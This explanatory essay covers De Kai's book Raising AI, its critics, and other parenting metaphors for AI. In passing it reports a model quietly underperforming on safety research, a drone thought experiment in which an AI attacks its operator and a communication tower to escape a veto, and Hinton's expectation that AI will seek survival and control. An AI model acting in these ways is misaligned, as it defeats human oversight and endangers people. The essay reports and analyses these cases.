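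So feeds can make people somewhat more hostile, but these results are nothing like the "exponential" effect in the preface. De Kai's best defence is that the results are averages. The disaster he fears needs only a few people with drones or a pathogen, and an experiment on several thousand volunteers could easily miss the one who is becoming another Caleb. That is a reason to worry about rare cases, but not evidence that feeds are driving whole societies towards destruction.

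### What twenty clicks can do

In a passage quoted by Georgetown University, De Kai advises readers to "click more on stories framed in contrasting perspectives" and on stories that explain other cultures. He also advises them to like or share respectful, fact-based discussions rather than insults or trolling. The parenting metaphor is meant to motivate readers to do this. The South China Morning Post quotes his observation that most adults say having children is what makes them most want to become better people.

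Suppose a user has clicked 40 times on posts from side A and 10 times on posts from side B, so B's share of the clicks is 10/50, or 20%. If the user then takes De Kai's advice and clicks on 20 more posts from B, the share rises to 30/70, or 43%, which is a big change in the data used to personalize that one person's feed.

Now suppose 100 million users started with the same record. Together they have made 5 billion clicks, so one user's 20 new clicks amount to 4 parts in a billion. If a tenth of the users do the same, they add 200 million clicks on B, and B's overall share rises from 20% to about 23% (1.2 billion out of 5.2 billion). One careful user can therefore retrain a personal feed but not the whole system, and even 10 million such users change the overall share only slightly.

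The example spreads the effect of each click evenly over everyone, but a real recommender uses a person's clicks mostly to predict what similar people will like, so 20 early likes could make a real difference to a new post that few people have seen. The example also treats the record as if it were the feed. A record that is 43% B does not produce a feed that is 43% B, because the company decides what the system should aim for, and the posts from B that the system predicts will get a reaction may be the most infuriating ones.

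The kind of reaction matters too. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), the mismatch between X users' values and their feeds came from replies. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but the algorithm seemed to learn more from them than from more common reactions, and people often replied to posts they disliked. This makes De Kai's advice about liking and sharing better than his advice about clicking, because liking a respectful post roughly conveys what the user means, while replying often does not. The study was observational, so it could not prove that replies caused the mismatch.

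Researchers have also tested platforms' buttons for correcting a feed. Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022) used data from 22,722 YouTube users who volunteered. According to Android Central's *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds*, the dislike button prevented 12% of unwanted recommendations and "not interested" prevented 11%. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023), by contrast, found that "not interested" was the most effective option, but nearly half of the users surveyed did not know it existed.

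TikTok responds more strongly, at least at first. Northeastern Global News (2026) describes an audit that used automated accounts to test the app's "Not Interested" button. Shopifreaks' *TikTok’s ‘not interested’ feedback cuts unwanted videos 84% but only briefly* (2026) reports that the button cut unwanted videos by about 84%, compared with 48% for skipping them. The videos gradually came back unless the account kept pressing the button, and showing interest again, even briefly, undid the effect. De Kai could fairly reply that children also need repeated correction.

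De Kai wants users to seek out something new, but all three audits tested whether they can get rid of something. The closest test of his advice is an earlier Facebook experiment, which the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* mentions for comparison. People subscribed to news outlets from the other political side, and their polarisation fell by 0.96 points on the 100-point scale. The benefit to these subscribers was small but real. The experiment gives no reason to think that Facebook's algorithm improved for everyone else.

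### Schools, laws and translators

Besides relying on clicks, De Kai wants the public to form something like parent-teacher associations (PTAs) for technology companies, which he compares to schools. "All of us parents cannot be absent from the PTA", he writes, because the companies need society's guidance on how much their systems should hide. But he doesn't think rules can replace individual effort, writing in the epilogue that "no amount of legal code can compensate for improper parenting".

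What happened at X suggests that companies' decisions matter more than users' clicks. After the study of X users' values appeared, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said that angry replies had indeed been the largest cause of ragebait and that X had known this. In his statement, quoted by 404 Media, he said X then gave predicted replies 15 times as much weight when the post came from a friend, and ragebait fell by an order of magnitude. If that is right, changing one weight reduced ragebait more than any plausible campaign of careful clicking would have. A PTA that could get companies to make such changes would be useful, but De Kai's comparison does not explain where it would get that power. A school has to listen to parents partly because they can complain to a school board or take their children elsewhere.

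Companies could also ask users what they want instead of guessing from clicks. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes controls that let people choose how much weight a feed should give to different values. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, users built feeds that reflected their values and differed substantially from engagement-ranked feeds. But people don't necessarily ask for the balance De Kai has in mind. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets by what users said they wanted to see, the results were less angry and less partisan, but possibly more of an echo chamber. Someone would still have to answer De Kai's question about whether the balance should be 50/50 or 80/20.

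De Kai's most ambitious remedy is to have AI help people understand each other. In the preface, he calls empathy the enemy of fear and hatred. He means cognitive empathy, the deliberate effort to see a matter as a member of another group sees it. This differs from sympathy, which is a reaction to someone else's feelings from one's own point of view, and from reflexes such as wincing when a stranger trips. Cognitive empathy is hard work, and people struggling to feed their families can seldom manage it. De Kai told the Secure Talk Podcast that Google Maps makes up for his poor sense of direction, and asked why AI could not help in the same way with the unconscious biases that evolution gave everyone.

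De Kai says his research has therefore moved from translating languages to "cultural translation", which would help people understand how another group frames an issue. The preface reports no results from this work. The closest thing to a test is one feed in Stray's experiment, where a language model replaced political posts with others it expected both Republicans and Democrats to value. Across all five feeds in the experiment, empathy for the other party did not increase. But choosing a post that both sides will value is much easier than explaining one side to the other, so this result is only weak evidence against De Kai's idea.

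Cultural translation also lacks an equivalent of the matched sentences that De Kai's first translator learned from, because no record pairs one group's way of expressing a grievance with another's. Today's language models could attempt the translation without one, but a smooth and sympathetic summary of the other side's views could easily leave out whatever that side cares about most. The summary would then be neginformation, and the people it described would be best placed to notice.

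## How was the book received, and who do its critics think the parents are?

Most reviewers liked *Raising AI*. Kirkus Reviews, an American magazine that booksellers and librarians use to choose stock, called it "clear and engaging" and praised its humour, diagrams and examples. Its reviewer found the advice detailed and thoughtful, but was reminded of Jorge Luis Borges's story about a map that grows as large as the land it covers. The reviewer also noted that De Kai does not dwell on the economics of AI companies. This is a serious gap in a book about who shapes AI, because what a company earns from a feed affects what it trains the feed to do.

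Caitlin Cacciatore, writing in Foreword Reviews, called the book "a compelling treatise". The magazine says it recommends only books it loves, so any review there was likely to be positive.

Mindplex published a more searching review by someone who picked up the book because of its title and already thought of AIs as "our mind children". The reviewer suspects that human beliefs are mostly "feeling" too. If true, this would help De Kai's case, because a system that learns by imitation could then pick up something like beliefs from its elders.

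The book also did well with business readers. Penguin Random House says that J.P. Morgan put it on a summer reading list and that the Next Big Idea Club named it a must-read for June 2025. In December 2025, the bookseller Porchlight included *Raising AI* on the 40-title longlist for its business book awards, according to Shelf Awareness' *Awards* (2025). Porchlight's *The Best Innovation & Creativity Books of 2025* (2025) recommends it and five others to people whose jobs involve building technology, although De Kai was writing mainly for people outside those jobs.

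De Kai presented the book at Georgetown on 15 October 2025, and two professors responded to his talk, according to *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer De Kai speaks at Georgetown*, from the university's Center for Digital Ethics. Nicoletta Pireddu, who directs Georgetown's humanities initiative, praised the book for identifying "concrete responsibilities each of us must take on". Katy Bohinc, a Georgetown graduate whom De Kai credits as his first editor, had the idea for the event, so the event was not an independent assessment of the book.

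Academic journals seem to have ignored the book so far. The Social Science Research Council lists it in an online bibliography, but with the publisher's description instead of an assessment.

Ordinary readers were more divided than professional reviewers. By May 2026, 33 people had rated the book on Goodreads, and 23 had given it four or five stars. An AI researcher wrote that the comparison with a child had given them a sense of responsibility. Another reader had expected a book about raising children in the age of AI, but enjoyed it anyway and liked the idea of PTA boards. Others complained that the metaphor felt stretched, the writing was bad, or De Kai could have made his case in far fewer pages. One found nothing interesting until about page 100.

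### The case against the public as parents

The fullest criticism is *Raising AI by lowering expectations*, published in 2026 on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. Its author, Ramya, had taken a course in AI safety and noticed how often researchers wrote about models as something to defend against. Ramya already thought AI was more like a child to raise than an enemy to contain, and still agrees with De Kai about that, but disagrees about who the parents are.

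As Ramya reads the book, De Kai's main evidence is that AIs copy the public the way children copy their parents. But children also copy siblings, classmates, teachers and neighbours, and copying doesn't make those people parents. A parent takes responsibility for a child, controls its early environment and helps to shape its values before it goes out into the world. Users can do none of this for an AI. On this view, liking a wider range of posts is just "harm reduction", a way for users to limit their exposure to a system they did not design and cannot alter. The evidence on clicks mostly supports this view, although users can change their own feeds quite a lot.

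Ramya also argues that AIs do not copy people at all, since they train on text, and text is not a parent. This argument is weaker, because people wrote the text, and the training experiments suggest that what people write about AI affects how models behave. But the writers did not set out to teach a model anything, and they have little control over what companies do with their words. De Kai's own copyright page bans AI training, which is about as much as a writer can try to do.

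Ramya then uses De Kai's own words against him. De Kai writes that scientists who design learning algorithms are in effect "inventing more advanced species of newborns", so Ramya compares them to evolution, because they determine what kinds of minds are possible. In Ramya's analogy, the engineers who train a model are its early parents, the companies that deploy it take over from them, and users are only the surrounding community. Regulation is like child protective services, which are supposed to step in when parents fail but are often underfunded and inconsistent, and sometimes harmful.

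The harshest charge is that the book blames the people with the least power. De Kai has credentials, a publisher and access to the people who build AI, yet he tells readers that they are the ones failing. Ramya compares him to an absentee parent and expects his advice to make readers feel helpless. The only collective step the book offers is forming a PTA, and it sends interested readers to a page on De Kai's website. Ten months after publication, Ramya found that the page only asked visitors to subscribe to his newsletter, which never mentioned PTAs.

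Some of this criticism is unfair. Cacciatore read the book as asking both citizens and corporations to parent AI, and as full of examples of big companies neglecting the job. The Goodreads reader who disliked the writing also credited De Kai with holding both users and developers responsible. De Kai also tried to influence a company directly by joining Google's council, but Google ended the council after nine days, which tends to support Ramya's view of who is in charge.

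De Kai in effect answered the main objection before Ramya made it, when he told the Georgetown University audience that people are still AI's role models even with guardrails and regulation. He is right, and Ramya accepts that users are influential, but someone can be a role model just by being there to copy. The preface tells readers to be "parental guardians and role models", and a guardian has to be able to make decisions for the child. De Kai's answer does not show that the public can make such decisions for AI.

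De Kai's preface suggests that he partly agrees. In the version Porchlight published, he quotes Wired cofounder Jane Metcalfe on a new divide between those building AI and "the rest of us", and he ends with "It takes a village", which is close to what Ramya says about users. If the public is the village, De Kai and Ramya disagree mainly about the word "parent". The word still matters, because whoever is called the parent can reasonably be expected to do most of the work.

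### Did technology chiefs beg for regulation?

Ramya also accuses De Kai of spreading neginformation himself. De Kai writes, without giving a source, that "the heads of big tech companies have actually begged for regulation", and names Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jeff Bezos of Amazon. Ramya replies that Bezos has publicly opposed regulation and offered to help the Trump administration cut federal rules. Zuckerberg did sign an open letter that called European data rules "fragmented and inconsistent", but according to Ramya, he wanted simpler rules so that Meta could more easily train AI on its users' data.

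De Kai was closer to the truth than this suggests. In *The Internet needs new rules. Let’s start in these four areas*, which ran in the Washington Post and also in the Los Angeles Times, Zuckerberg (2019) asked for new regulation of harmful content, elections, privacy and the transfer of data between services. He suggested that outside bodies could set standards for harmful content and measure companies against them. He also wanted privacy laws that would let authorities punish companies such as Facebook for their mistakes. Bezos made a narrower request. GeekWire reported in September 2019 that he called facial recognition "a perfect example of where regulation is needed".

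But "begged" is too strong, and it hides what the two men wanted. According to *Facebook chief wants 'more active' govt role regulating internet* (2019), Facebook had long resisted government intervention and had apparently changed course to help steer the debate. Amazon's policy team was drafting its own facial recognition rules when Bezos spoke. A few hours later, technology trade groups sent Congress a letter asking it not to ban police use of the software. Zuckerberg's complaint about fragmented rules was consistent with his 2019 article, in which he had already asked for one global framework instead of laws that vary by country and state.

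De Kai's claim is roughly true but misleading, and Ramya is right to call it neginformation. Ramya's rebuttal is also misleading, because it leaves out what Zuckerberg and Bezos asked for in 2019.

The Kirkus Reviews summary gives a better version of De Kai's argument. De Kai notes that companies would prefer industry-wide guidelines because responsible controls are unprofitable. If only one company calms its feed, it may lose users to rivals, but a rule that binds every company removes this disadvantage. A company facing this problem can sincerely want regulation and still lobby for a weak version.

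Ramya objects more strongly to how the book describes neurodivergent people, a group that includes people with autism. De Kai compares AI's logic to neurodivergence and repeatedly uses the outdated term "idiot-savant". He also writes that neurodivergent people are "sorely lacking common sense and emotional intelligence", a claim he supports only by saying that "most folks agree". This lapse is odd because the book asks readers to see things from other groups' point of view.

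### Fear and danger

De Kai and Ramya both want less fear in discussions of AI. A commenter on the essay objected that anyone who criticises fear has to address the arguments that AI is dangerous, which Ramya had not done and De Kai apparently hadn't either. People make a new technology safe by finding its dangers and engineering around them. The commenter compared the advice to telling Native Americans that their fear of European settlers was the problem.

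Ramya conceded that the essay did not cover those arguments but rejected the comparison. Native Americans had no control over the settlers, whereas people are building AI and still deciding on its design, training data and uses. This is a good point about who can reduce the danger, but it doesn't establish how great the danger is. People do not fully control the AI they build, as OpenAI found when one of its models quietly did worse work on safety research.

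The commenter was judging the book from Ramya's description and was only partly right. De Kai's preface covers plenty of dangers, including drones and bioweapons, but largely sets aside the possibility that AIs themselves might turn on people. De Kai treats that possibility mainly as a Hollywood staple, though a threat that is popular in films can still be real.

### When the parent is a company

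Ramya leaves open whether the parenting metaphor would still work if its users directed it at AI companies. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) had already directed it at them. It criticises developers for adding values to a language model only after it has learned everything else, and compares the result to a pig wearing lipstick. It proposes that developers instead turn the training data into something like one life story, told in the first person and in a chosen order, with values throughout. The aim is a model that could not function without its values. The proposal is worth considering but untested. Tice and colleagues also found that good examples worked nearly as well when they came late, which suggests that an early start may matter less for a model than for a child.

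Anthropic has gone further in practice. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which is addressed to Claude, describes the character and values the company wants its general-access Claude models to have. In *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026), Amanda Askell says that some of the training teaches the model what the document contains. She says the model also writes conversations to which the document might apply and considers how it should respond according to the full text, to produce examples for further training. As in Anthropic's earlier constitutional AI, a model also judges competing answers to guide the training, now with the full document as the standard.

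Much of the roughly 20,000-word constitution explains the reasons behind it, because Askell and colleagues think an unexplained rule can teach the wrong lesson. If Anthropic trained Claude to always recommend professional help when someone raised an emotional topic, even when this didn't help the person, Claude might learn that it is the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself than about helping people. This worry fits the experiment in which training a model on insecure code made it misbehave much more widely.

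Askell and colleagues cautiously compare their work to parenting. They write that shaping Claude's personality is like raising a child or an animal in some ways, but is "also quite different". Anthropic has much more influence over Claude than a parent has over a child, and a commercial incentive that might affect which traits it encourages. Askell was less guarded in an interview, where she likened the task to discovering that your six-year-old is a kind of genius who will see through any dishonesty.

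The greater influence supports Ramya's claim that developers are the parents. The commercial incentive raises the subject that Kirkus found missing from De Kai's book, since most parents do not make a living by selling their child's help. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure.

The constitution also gives the public little role. Askell says that many decisions about Claude's behaviour come to her, and that she might take the hardest to more senior people. Legal scholars, AI researchers, a priest and a bishop were among the outsiders who commented on the document, and several Claude models also gave feedback. Users can read the result, which helps them tell whether the company intended a bad behaviour or made a mistake in training, but reading it does not let them take part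 in raising the AI, as De Kai's PTA would.

### Letting go

Parents eventually give up control, and De Kai touches on this: Mindplex reports that he discusses planning for "retirement" as AI moves beyond human control. Chirag Shah, a professor at the University of Washington, makes giving up control central to his own book, also called *Raising AI*. He worked on it for five years without knowing how it would end, according to the University of Washington Information School's *In 'Raising AI,' professor draws parallels from parenthood* (2026). The ending came from raising his own children. When they were in kindergarten, he could control nearly everything in their lives, and he knew that it would not last.

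Shah (2026), in an essay about *Raising AI* on the website Rorotoko, argues that containing AI will fail for the same reason. His example is a story about a military drone that attacked its human operator because the operator could veto its strikes. When the team penalised it for this, it attacked the communication tower instead. Shah admits that this may have been just a thought experiment, and the US Air Force colonel who made the story famous later said that it was. The story illustrates Shah's point that a system can get around a rule, but it is not evidence for that point.

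Shah proposes giving AI autonomy in three stages. In "conformity", an AI with narrow abilities follows strict rules. In "consultation", people explain and negotiate as its abilities broaden. "Collaboration" is a partnership that begins once the AI has surpassed people in some domains. He stresses that he is "borrowing the method, not the sentiment", and is not calling AI a child. But people developed that method on children, and as Yudkowsky pointed out, much of how children turn out depends on what they inherit.

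*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) has a similar plan, called "autonomy-supporting parenting". Developers would align an AI at first, then gradually reduce the alignment as it developed, because constant control might lead to competition and resistance.

It is hard to decide when to give an AI more independence. In Shah's summary, the answer depends on what the AI can do, and chess programs surpassed people in one domain decades ago. Askell and colleagues instead aim to give Claude more autonomy "as trust increases", and they say that people first need better tools for judging an AI and more experience of how it behaves. Until then, they want Claude not to undermine human oversight, even when it is confident that it is right. Trust is the better condition, because a system can become more capable without becoming better behaved.

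Kate Darling's *The New Breed*, which another commenter recommended to Ramya, avoids the difficulty by comparing robots to pets. But many researchers expect AI to eventually outsmart its owners, which pets don't do.

### Humanity as the baby

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, reverses the roles of parent and child. "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies", he said of AI, according to Fortune (2025). Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reports his proposal that AI should have "maternal instincts". Hinton expects superintelligent AI to want to survive and gain more control, so he thinks people will not be able to dominate it. The only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother.

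A baby's control is limited, though. It can get its mother out of bed at night, but it can't decide where the family lives. If Hinton's plan worked, AI would look after people without leaving them in charge, whereas De Kai hopes the public will guide AI.

The two ideas could still describe the same family at different times, since many people who raise children later depend on them. But Hinton's version also needs someone to instill the instinct, which would again be the developers' job. Entrepreneur reports that Hinton did not know how to do this technically but thought it vital that researchers try.
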